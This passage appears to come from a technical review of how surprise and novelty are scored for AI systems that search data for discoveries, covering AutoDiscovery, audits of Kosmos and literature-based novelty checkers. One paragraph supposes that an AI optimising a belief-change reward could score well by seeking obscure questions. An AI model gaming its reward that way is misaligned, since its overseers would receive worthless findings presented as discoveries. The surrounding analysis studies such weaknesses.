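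Lijffijt and colleagues applied the score to 1,994 US districts with more than 120 demographic columns. The top pattern was a high rate of violent crime in districts where many mothers were unmarried when they gave birth. On the dataset's scale, the average rate was 0.53 in these districts and 0.24 overall. They describe the pattern as highly informative for a user with no prior expectations. For a criminologist who already expected the difference, the background would have to include that expectation, and the pattern would score much lower.

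The background can change which patterns rank highest. In *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010), De Bie looked for groups of words that occur together in 859 abstracts from a data-mining conference. An older method, which favours patterns that cover a large part of the data, returned "data" with "algorithm", "paper" with "propose", and common single words such as "show". When De Bie used a background containing the frequency of each word and the length of each abstract, the top results included the words of technical terms such as "support vector machine", "naive Bayes" and "nearest neighbour".

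These results are much more informative, but they are hardly discoveries for a data-mining researcher, who already knows all these terms. The list also included "state" with "art", "play" with "role", and "take" with "account". These stock expressions looked surprising because the background contained nothing about English phrases. The method also produced random tables about 30 times faster than shuffling when several were needed, and it could calculate the scores without any.

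A pattern with high information content may not hold in new data, so a trainer would still need to test it on held-out data. De Bie's framework is for people who want to understand the table itself, whatever process produced it. When the background includes only the overall readmission rate, pattern (e) carries six or seven bits, more than (a) or the updated (d), even though it is a chance finding.

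### Random genes as a baseline for Kosmos

A null model describes what the data would look like if a claim had nothing special behind it. The usual null model assumes no association, which is a poor baseline in fields where almost everything is related. Nusrat and Nusrat used a more demanding null model in *When AI Does Science* (2025) to audit three claims Kosmos made about radiation biology. They reconstructed each analysis and repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets in place of the ones Kosmos named.

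The first claim was that the activity of five DNA damage response genes before radiation predicts how strongly cells then activate the targets of p53, a protein that helps cells respond to DNA damage. The second was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly radiation changes the activity of two larger groups of genes in breast cancer cells. The third was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

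| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes or sets at least as strong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five damage response genes | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| 12-gene score, ranking of patients | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% | Ambiguous overall |
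| 12-gene score, size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% | Ambiguous overall |

The prostate result shows most clearly what the comparison with random genes adds. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a score puts in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hazard ratio means that each one-point rise in the score went with 2.46 times the risk of recurrence. In a standard test against no effect, this ratio had a p-value of 0.007, which most journals would accept. Yet more than a third of the random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score partly reflects how fast cells divide, which affects the activity of many genes and was already known to predict recurrence. They warn that an AI may often find "known patterns under new guises".

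The verdict "refuted" is too strong for the first claim. Four cell lines have 24 possible orderings, and 18 of them give a rank correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 orderings), so an ordinary test could not have reached the 0.05 threshold whatever the data showed. Neither Kosmos nor the audit had enough evidence to settle whether the claim is true.

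The support for CDO1 is also uncertain. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 predicted the response at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos chose CDO1 after comparing thousands of genes in this dataset, we would expect selection alone to place it in the top 0.4%. The audit used the same data as Kosmos, so it cannot rule this out. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge the reuse and call for tests on independent datasets. They also note that random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same biological pathway tend to vary together.

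The comparison also does not test whether a finding is new. Even if someone had already published the link between CDO1 and the radiation response, the gene would have stood out from the random ones just as clearly.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

All these methods depend on someone stating what is known in a form a program can use. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) contrasts maximum-entropy methods with those that look for patterns to compress the data. Compression methods bring in background knowledge only indirectly, through the choice of patterns and encoding. Maximum-entropy methods require explicit assumptions, but they can accept corrections from the user during the search.

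Stating everything an analyst already knows is a large task. *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019), which applies De Bie's score to networks, concedes that it may be "impossible to accurately represent all expectations of an analyst". A doctor would have to consider 1,770 pairs of columns in the hospital's table, and then every combination of three. Each omission can let a trivial pattern through. For example, if nobody enters the fact that the hospital charges by the day, the link between bills and length of stay will look like a major discovery.

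A rough statement of what is known removes only part of the surprise. Suppose someone enters a lung disease rate of 10% for smokers, when the rate in the table is 15%. Among 5,000 smokers, that difference carries about 93 bits. The link between smoking and lung disease would carry well over 200 bits if nobody had mentioned it, so the rough figure helps, but the link still looks far more surprising than pattern (e), which carries six or seven bits. De Bie's framework could accept a range of rates instead of a single figure, but most people who know that smoking harms the lungs couldn't say what range to expect in a particular hospital.

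The background model can also be too rigid. If it gives a pregnant male patient a probability of zero, a single such record has infinite information content, and a typing error ranks as the most interesting pattern in the table. The model therefore needs to include a realistic rate of recording errors.

The calculations become harder as the list of known facts grows. If the list contains only row and column totals, the distribution is simple because every entry in the table is independent of the others. Facts about combinations of columns make the entries depend on each other. The 2020 survey describes an algorithm by Dalleiger and Vreeken that approximates the distribution efficiently by splitting it into smaller parts.

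Language-model agents state their hypotheses in ordinary sentences, so a person or another program has to choose a precise reading before the score can be calculated. "Older smokers recover slowly" could refer to length of stay, readmission or a later diagnosis, and "older" could mean over 60 or over 75. Each reading has its own probability under the background, and so its own score.

Explanations are even harder to encode, because a background distribution assigns probabilities to tables of data and not to what produced them. It can assign a probability to the low rate of dementia among users of the drug in pattern (f), but not to the claim that the drug protects the brain.

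## Measuring surprise as a change in the model's beliefs

A language model has absorbed much published knowledge and can respond to a hypothesis in ordinary words. A trainer can therefore use one to measure surprise without having to write down what is already known, such as the fact that hospitals charge by the day. The trainer asks the model whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the result of the analysis, and asks again. If the answers change, the result was unexpected.

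AutoDiscovery, the open-ended search system that Agarwal and colleagues presented in 2025, uses this change as its reward. The measure, Bayesian surprise, comes from a 2005 study of human attention by Itti and Baldi. Agarwal and colleagues chose it partly because Shi and Evans had found in 2023 that research combining ideas in surprising ways tends to have greater impact. But that finding concerns published research, which authors and reviewers had already judged worth publishing, whereas improbable results from an automated search have not been screened in this way.

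### Turning answers into a score

The software first asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. After the analysis, the software asks another n times with the results in the prompt.

It then converts the answers into Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability. Here that is the probability θ that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and it narrows as a and b grow. The starting point is Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each "true" adds one to the first number and each "false" adds one to the second. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before the analysis and k₂ times after it, then:

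prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Suppose the AI tests pattern (f), the lower rate of dementia among users of a certain drug. The model answers "true" in two of 10 samples before seeing the result and in nine of 10 after. The prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25, and the posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55.

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler distance between the two distributions:

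surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as the posterior puts more probability on values that were unlikely under the prior. In the example it is about 2.4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or 3.5 bits.

Distance alone would still reward trivial patterns. A model will say that pregnant patients are female every time, before and after the analysis, which turns Beta(11, 1) into Beta(21, 1). The belief has become firmer, so the distance is 0.17 nats. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count a finding as surprising only if the mean crosses 0.5. Pattern (f) goes from 0.25 to 0.55 and counts. Patterns (a) to (d) start near 1 and stay there, so they score zero. Pattern (e), the chance finding about blood type B and Tuesdays, could wrongly count as surprising, because a sensible model would doubt it at first and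 a p-value of 0.02 might change its answers.

The crossing rule gives odd results at the extremes. With 10 samples, a doubted hypothesis counts only if the "true" answers before and after add up to at least 10. A move from 4 to 6 therefore qualifies with a distance of just 0.26 nats, while a move from 0 to 9 fails despite a distance of 4.7 nats. Overconfidence is also a known problem with Bayesian surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a variant that tries to correct for it by comparing the observer's current belief with that of a naive learner who started from a flat prior.

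The posterior also differs from what the model believes after seeing the result, because the formula pools its answers from before and after. In the example, 90% of the later answers were "true", but the posterior mean is only 0.55. Agarwal and colleagues defend pooling with a small experiment on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. The model's prior mean was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51, as if its earlier knowledge had been lost. Pooling gave 0.74. This is a reasonable repair, but it fixes the weight of the evidence in advance. Under Bayes' rule, a study of a million patients should move a belief much further than a study of 50. Here both count as n answers, and the size of the study matters only if it changes those answers.

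### Searching where surprises have turned up

The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis follows up an earlier one. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. In each round, the software does four things:

1. It chooses a promising earlier hypothesis.
2. It shows the model that hypothesis and its ancestors, with their results, and asks for a new experiment and a prediction of its outcome.
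3. It has the model write and run the code, with up to six attempts, and then samples the model's beliefs.
4. It records a 1 for a surprise or a 0 otherwise, and updates the totals for every hypothesis higher up the branch.

The choice in the first step depends on this score:

score = surprises in branch / visits to branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced more surprises per visit, and the second favours branches that the search has visited less. Suppose a parent has had 40 visits. One branch has produced 6 surprises in 20 visits, and another has produced 1 in 5. If C is 1, their scores are about 0.91 and 1.41, so the search picks the second branch. If C were zero, the search would be greedy and pick the first branch. A further rule, progressive widening, allows a hypothesis more direct follow-ups as its visits increase.

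Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with GPT-4o and 500 hypotheses per dataset. They compared it with four other ways of choosing hypotheses: independent sampling, a single chain of follow-ups, greedy search, and beam search, which keeps only the best eight candidates at each level. All used the same reward. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, the advantage over greedy search disappeared.

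A much faster method also did fairly well. A conventional program enumerated up to a million subgroups of the data and ran simple tests on them in under ten minutes. After a language model removed duplicates, an average of 109 surprising patterns remained. AutoDiscovery took about 75 seconds per hypothesis, so testing 500 one at a time would take over ten hours. The conventional program needed some manual preparation for each dataset and found only shallow patterns, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest using it for the first stage of a search.

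### Whether people were surprised too

These counts measure only how often a result surprised the model. To find out whether people would be surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses, taken from searches of four datasets under four rewards. One reward was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and rewarded the share of "yes" answers.

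| Reward used in the search | Surprised the raters | Average interest (0 to 1) | Average usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The gap in the first column is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 71% for Bayesian surprise. The gaps in the other two are small. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings could also mean that the surprising hypotheses were no more interesting than the others.

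The raters were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or statistics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, and lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. They earned $16.68 an hour, and the median rater took 20 minutes to rate 20 hypotheses. The screening covered only broad fields, none of which was economics or psychology, although the paper's abstract calls the raters domain experts. Raters who considered themselves very familiar with a dataset were surprised by 62% of the findings.

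Raters read a hypothesis and moved a slider between "false" and "true", but were not asked whether a result was surprising. They were presumably counted as surprised if they moved the slider away from the analysis's answer. If so, a mistaken analysis would be counted as surprising to any rater who knew the right answer, and the 67% would include some of the system's errors. The comparison also favours Bayesian surprise, because it is the only one of the four rewards that depends on a result contradicting an expectation. The study is good evidence that educated people share many of the model's expectations, but it doesn't show how many of the surprises were true or new.

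Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's developers, says in The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data* that "surprising" means worth looking at, and that perhaps one or two of the surprising findings would merit a paper.

### Surprises that earlier findings foreshadowed

The original system scores every hypothesis against the beliefs the model had at the start. If pattern (f) surprises the model, the same pattern among women will probably surprise it again, and so will the same pattern among patients over 70. The tree search makes this worse by returning to branches that have already produced surprising results. The system removes duplicates at the end of a run, but it is instructed to treat two hypotheses as the same only if their contexts are identical, so it would keep both the version for women and the version for patients over 70.

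Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured the problem in a June 2026 follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They gave neuroscience and social science experts hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts judged that earlier results foreshadowed 13 of the 44 neuroscience findings that had counted as surprising (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 45%.

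The researchers then let the model see earlier results before it gave its prior belief. They tested this on five datasets, with three runs per dataset and 200 hypotheses per run. They counted a surprise whenever the model's average answer moved by at least 0.3. The original method produced about 85 surprises per run. Retrieving the 25 most similar earlier results removed about 32, or 37%. Showing the model every earlier result removed only 28 and, in longer runs, used over eight times as much text.

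The paper describes this 37% as spurious surprises, but it is a net figure. Retrieval removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. A new surprise arises when earlier results lead the model to expect the wrong outcome. Some of these may be valuable, since a result that breaks a pattern often deserves further study. Others may only mean that the model drew a poor analogy.

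Using the corrected measure as the reward made no difference to the number of surprises the search found. One likely reason is that the reward arrives after the analysis, when the budget is already spent. At that stage it can only steer the search between branches, and within a branch the system still picked at random from a list of untested ideas. So the researchers changed how it picks:

- A filter discards an idea if earlier results alone move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
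- A diversity rule prefers the idea that is least similar in meaning to its nearest predecessors.
- A duplicate check runs during the search instead of after it.

These rules catch different hypotheses. If the system has just tested an unusual hypothesis, the exact opposite is also unlike most earlier ideas. The diversity rule would favor this opposite hypothesis, but the filter would discard it because its answer is now obvious. A repeat of an unsurprising hypothesis passes the filter because the model's belief in it hardly changes, and only the duplicate check removes it.

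Together the changes raised the yield by 31%, or about 41 surprises in a run of 500. The gain over the old search plus the duplicate check was 13%, so roughly half of the improvement came from not testing the same thing twice. The yield is again a count of the model's own surprises, and no expert judged the additional findings. If an early result is wrong, it shifts the model's belief about related hypotheses, and the filter may then discard the tests that would have exposed the error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress hypotheses that deserve another look under stronger or conflicting evidence.

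### When the model is merely ignorant

Updating beliefs during a run does not fix gaps in what the model knew at the start. The main example in *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), which announced a hosted version of the tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates the problem. In breast cancer data, the system found that patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in the gene TP53 than chance would predict. The model's mean belief in this finding rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the oncologists working with Ai2 found the signal striking.

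The showcase finding was a rediscovery. *Clinical next generation sequencing to identify actionable aberrations* reported in 2015 that mutations in the two genes tended not to occur together in cancer patients, with a p-value of 0.00004. In 2024, *Aberrant p53 immunostaining patterns in breast carcinoma of no special type* reported the same inverse relationship in breast cancer. The finding still counted as a surprise because the model's initial beliefs favored neither answer.

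Ai2 suggested that the two mutations may have the same effect, or that cells with both may die. The 2015 paper raised a more mundane possibility, that each mutation dominates a different type of breast cancer. In the 2024 data, PIK3CA mutations occurred in 55% of hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumours but in only 8% of triple-negative tumours. If TP53 mutations are concentrated in triple-negative tumours, a table that mixes the types will show the pattern even if neither mutation affects the other.

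The model recognises many established facts. Paulson, Stanton and Reitz report in *Revealing What Was Missed* that AutoDiscovery reproduced well-known results, such as the higher frequency of BRAF mutations in younger melanoma patients, and classified them as unsurprising. The reward therefore excludes rediscoveries that the model can recall but still counts the others.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues revised the scoring, partly to distinguish ignorance from doubt. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim but can answer only "true" or "false" will say "true" every time, which makes the belief look firmer than it is. The model can now choose from five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It can also decline to comment, which adds nothing to either number in the Beta distribution. The reward is now proportional to the change in the mean,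 and it no longer drops to zero just below a threshold.

The revised scoring represents ignorance better, but it also rewards it. Take 10 samples, and suppose that the model always answers "definitely true" after the analysis. The rise in the mean then depends on its earlier answers:

| Ten answers before the analysis | Mean before | Mean after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely false" | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
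| "Uncertain" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| "Cannot comment" | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

A hypothesis about which the model has no prior belief gets as much reward as one that overturns a unanimous belief. An AI that optimises this reward could therefore score well by looking for obscure questions, and most datasets contain plenty. If the trainer replaced the hospital's column names with codes, even "pregnant patients are female" would count as a major surprise, because the model couldn't tell what the columns meant.

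### When the analysis is wrong

A coding error can also produce a surprise, and faulty analyses are more common among the surprises than among all analyses. Two annotators from the AutoDiscovery team checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged that 98% of the programs faithfully carried out the planned experiment. Suppose that in a run of 500 analyses, the faulty 2%, or 10 analyses, give the opposite of the right answer, and that the model's expectations are right 95% of the time. About 25 of the 490 sound analyses will contradict the model. Nine or ten of the faulty ones will too, because a reversed answer contradicts the model whenever the model is right. More than a quarter of the surprises would then come from coding errors.

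As the model's knowledge improves, a larger share of its surprises come from faulty analyses. If its expectations were right 99% of the time, the sound analyses would produce about five surprises and the faulty ones would still produce ten. A more knowledgeable model therefore needs more reliable code, or a second, independent analysis of every surprise before it is rewarded.

In the 2025 experiments, surprises more often came from data that failed to support a hypothesis the model had expected to hold. This is a related weakness because such results are easy to produce by accident, although they can be valuable when they contradict a common belief. One analysis in the paper's appendix used data from 80 brain donors to test whether education alters the link between the spread of Alzheimer's-type damage and scores on a memory and thinking test. It found no sign of this (p = 0.98), and the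 program's output warned of possible numerical problems because some of the variables were so closely related. A model that had expected an effect might revise its belief, even though a sample of 80 people could easily miss one.

### Noise and learning progress

Researchers met a version of this problem decades ago in work on artificial curiosity. If an agent earns a reward whenever its predictions are wrong, it can get stuck watching random static on a television, which it will never learn to predict. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, recount how Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, answered this "noisy TV problem". He proposed rewarding learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink:

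reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a model tries to predict whether each hospital bill ends in an even number. It is wrong half the time at first and still wrong half the time after 10,000 bills, so it earns no reward. If its average error in predicting length of stay falls from three days to two, it earns a reward for that improvement, but nothing more once it has learned what it can. Trivial patterns also earn nothing if the model already knows them. In a later version, Schmidhuber measured progress by how much the model can shorten its description of everything it has observed.

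AutoDiscovery rewards a change in belief rather than an error, so pure noise would not keep earning rewards. Pattern (e) is harder to deal with because it looks like a result. It may change the model's answers about blood type B and Tuesdays, but the model doesn't learn that such patterns usually fail, so the next one, about blood type O and Thursdays, can produce just as much surprise. A system that rewarded learning progress would give no reward for (e), because knowing it would not improve predictions for new patients. The test has to use new patients because a model can always improve its predictions for old ones by memorising them.

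Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most language-model agents are not curious in this sense. They say a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions based on what it expects to learn, and retain the improvement after the observations have left its working context. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose its own questions. Of the three most promising systems they discuss, they consider AutoDiscovery the closest to meeting this last condition, although people still supply its datasets. But its results remain in the search tree and never update the model. The follow-up partly addresses this by retrieving earlier results, which changes what the model reads before answering but not the model itself.

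Learning progress can be hard to estimate. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, this is why a system called WorldLLM did better with a reward for prediction error than with one for learning progress. Estimating progress would be especially hard in a data search, where the model would have to learn from each finding and then be tested on enough new data to detect a small improvement. *CURIO* (2026), a system that trains a model while it searches for better algorithms and scientific solutions, still adds a reward for plain prediction error. Its developers caution that high prediction error does not by itself show that an idea is new or will lead to improvement.

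### A field test on breast cancer data

The most informative test of AutoDiscovery so far used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public database that researchers have studied for years. *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues, August 2026) describes two runs on the database's records of 1,097 breast cancer patients. Several members of the team work at Ai2, so the study isn't an independent evaluation. Amayuelas and colleagues, who are outsiders, assessed the system's design but ran no experiments on it.

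In the first run, the system received only a basic description of the data. It tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents each, and 27 became more credible after the analysis. The researchers judged none of them clinically useful. An oncologist then recognised one of the 27 as a duplicate and spent about four hours commenting on the other 26. The comments were 1 to 47 words long and pointed out limitations or clinical value.

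With these comments in its instructions, the system tested 500 more hypotheses, and 108 became more credible. Many reflected familiar biology. The researchers concentrated on the 13 for which the model's mean belief had risen by more than 0.2. The third of these was that two immune checkpoint genes are more active in lobular breast cancers, which start in the milk-producing glands, than in the more common ductal cancers. Checkpoint genes help restrain immune attacks, and some cancer drugs block their effects. Doctors have generally considered lobular tumours poor candidates for such drugs, and several trials have excluded them.

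The researchers checked the claim in a separate European dataset with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours of the most common subtype. Both genes were only slightly more active in the lobular tumours, with medians of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene (p = 0.034) and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other (p = 0.032). They also found more immune cells carrying the checkpoint protein PD-1 in tissue from 12 lobular tumours than in six samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that the immune system is active in lobular tumours, but it does not test the original claim, which compared lobular with ductal cancer.

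GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data* presented the result as something researchers had missed for years. Majumder and colleagues are more careful, citing earlier studies of the same database that had suggested stronger immune responses in lobular cancer. They describe their own contribution as showing this across subtypes, without a starting hypothesis, and in tissue samples. They also expect some of the system's other surprises, which they lacked the resources to check, to turn out wrong.

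## Searching the literature for earlier discoveries

AutoDiscovery counted the link between PIK3CA and TP53 mutations as a surprise even though a paper had reported it in 2015. A literature search could have found that paper. Several AI research systems already run such searches, usually to screen ideas for new research. A trainer could run the same search on each pattern an AI finds and withhold the reward if someone has already published it.

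### How an automatic check works

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a typical version, which Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024 to screen research proposals. It uses Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers:

1. A language model reads the proposal and writes a search query.
2. The model reads the results and writes another query. It stops after collecting 100 papers or searching ten times.
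3. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
4. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and decides whether the two are substantially similar. One match is enough to discard the proposal.

Each step can fail. A query can miss earlier work that uses different words. The hospital's table might list the drug in pattern (f) by its brand name and the illness as "dementia", while the papers use the drug's chemical name and write "cognitive decline". A language model can usually supply such synonyms, but it has more trouble when two groups have invented separate terms for the same thing. In one AI-written proposal, the "resonance graph" turned out to be what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected.

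Retrieval fails when the result is not in the text the search engine covers. A study with 60 variables could print all 1,770 correlations in a supplement and mention only three in its abstract, so a search of abstracts would miss the rest. It would also miss anything researchers found but never published. Ranking can fail for a much-studied drug, because hundreds of papers may discuss it together with dementia, and the one with the matching result may rank eleventh.

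The final comparison is difficult because two findings can be nearly identical and still differ in the part that matters. Here are some invented papers that a search for pattern (f) might return:

| Earlier finding | What differs from (f) | Is (f) a rediscovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the drug in another country develop dementia less often | The population | Yes |
| Users with diabetes develop dementia less often | The context | Partly, since (f) extends the result to other patients |
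| Users develop dementia more often | The direction | No, and the conflict needs an explanation |
| Users have fewer strokes | The outcome | No, but (f) is less surprising because strokes can cause dementia |

A general question about similarity can blur these distinctions, so it is safer to compare the variables, the relationship and the context separately. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues took a similar approach to research ideas in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025). Their checker gathers papers by keyword and by matching short passages, then uses a language model to rank them by how well they match particular facets of the idea, such as its purpose and mechanism. They report about 13% higher agreement than existing checkers.

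### Patterns that nobody would publish

These systems screen research ideas. Checking patterns the same way poses an extra problem, because the check treats the absence of an earlier paper as a sign of novelty, and researchers don't publish everything they know. No journal would print a study showing that pregnant patients are female, so a search for pattern (a) might find no match. A search for pattern (e) would probably find none either, because nobody has had a reason to study blood type B and Tuesdays. Pattern (c), on smoking and lung disease, would match thousands of papers.

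A reward based only on a literature search would favor unpublished truisms and chance findings over important facts that have already been published. Irrelevant conditions make this worse because they can make a known pattern look new. There may be no paper on lung disease among smokers with blood type A, and there is almost certainly none on smokers admitted to hospital on a Tuesday. The search is useful only for patterns that have already passed tests for triviality, redundancy and chance.

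Even then, a literature search may turn up nothing because nobody has looked for the pattern, or because others looked, didn't find it and didn't write that up. A search engine can't distinguish these cases, but in the second, the AI's result is more likely to be an accident.

### Experts who looked for the source

Si and colleagues found that human experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi suspected the experts had missed earlier work because nobody had asked them to look for it. They gave 13 specialists in language technology 50 AI-written documents and told them to assume each one was plagiarized and search for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's method. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research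 papers.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

Seven of the 50 documents scored 5 and five scored 4 with the authors' agreement, a total of 12, or 24%. Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the figure was 36%. Only two documents scored 1. Confirmed cases were more common among the showcase examples (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36).

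Telling people to assume plagiarism encourages them to find it, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figure already includes those corrections. With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37%. Researchers often reinvent methods too, and the study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI systems reinvent them more often.

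The wording of the reviewers' task matters. One of the showcase proposals had passed both the automatic check and Si's expert reviewers, yet it matched a published method step by step, and the researchers behind that method confirmed the match. A trainer who uses human reviewers should therefore ask them to search for an earlier discovery, not just to rate how new a finding seems.

### How much the search misses

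Gupta and Pruthi also tested the automatic checkers directly. They took 480 papers on 12 topics and had GPT-4o disguise each one as a new proposal. They then measured how often two models recognised the copies under different conditions:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Searches of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
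| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at recognising a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If they recognised a source just as often when it came from a search, the search must have found it for about 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, each checked 36 of the disguised proposals and detected none.

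The last row matters for measures that use a model's beliefs as a stand-in for human knowledge, because a model may have read a paper in training and still fail to connect it with a reworded version. GPT-4o probably did better than Claude because it had written the disguised versions. But recognising a reworded method is harder than judging whether a plain statement is true, so a measure based on beliefs may miss less than this row suggests.

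The test included no original proposals, so it can't measure false alarms, and a checker that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%. The searches were also shorter than usual, with at most five rounds and 50 papers. Both models date from 2024, and current ones can probably write better queries and read more of each paper, but better queries won't retrieve results that no search engine covers.

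In other ways the test was too easy. Each disguised proposal came from a single paper, whereas an AI trying to be original may combine several. When Si's system screens its own proposals, the check removes only about 1% of them. If 7 in 36 of the remaining proposals are derivative, as the experts found, then about 20 of every 100 original proposals are derivative, and the check removes at most one of those 20.

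The consequences depend on how many rediscoveries the AI reports. Suppose it searches a well-studied dataset and reports 100 true, non-trivial patterns, of which 90 are rediscoveries. A check that catches 68.5% of the rediscoveries removes about 62 and misses 28. Even if the check keeps all ten new patterns, about three-quarters of the patterns that pass are old. If only ten of the 100 were rediscoveries, about 3% of those that pass would be old. A search that finds no earlier report is therefore the weakest evidence of novelty in the most heavily studied fields, and most public datasets come from those fields.

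### Distance from other papers

Some checkers measure how far an idea is from published work instead of comparing claims. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025) built one such measure, Relative Neighbor Density, in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*. Their database covers about 25 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints, mainly from physics, mathematics and computer science, and stores each abstract as a list of 1,024 numbers.

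The measure first calculates the average distance from an idea x to its Q nearest papers:

ND(x) = (1/Q) × Σ d(x, xₖ), for k from 1 to Q

Here d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The measure then finds the P papers nearest to the idea and calculates ND for each of them in the same way:

score = 100 × (number of the P papers with ND no greater than ND(x)) / P

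Wang and colleagues set P to 100 and Q to 50. Suppose an idea has an average distance of 0.30 from its 50 nearest papers. If 83 of its 100 nearest papers have an average distance of 0.30 or less from their own neighbours, the idea scores 83, which means it lies in a sparser area than most of the papers around it.

The comparison with neighbours matters because some fields are more crowded than others. Wang and colleagues tested several measures on papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the journal *Nature Medicine*. The results below give the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen "novel" paper above a randomly chosen "non-novel" one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

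| Measure | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown ten similar papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

Plain distance did well on each set separately but worse than guessing on the two combined. Typical distances in the two fields differed so much that old papers from one often scored above new papers from the other.

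However, the test has a serious flaw, because a rule that called every paper from 2024 or later novel would have scored a perfect 1.0. The "novel" examples were 80 NeurIPS papers from 2024 whose reviewers had praised their novelty and 66 *Nature Medicine* papers from 2024 and 2025. The "non-novel" examples were 99 older, highly cited papers from each source.

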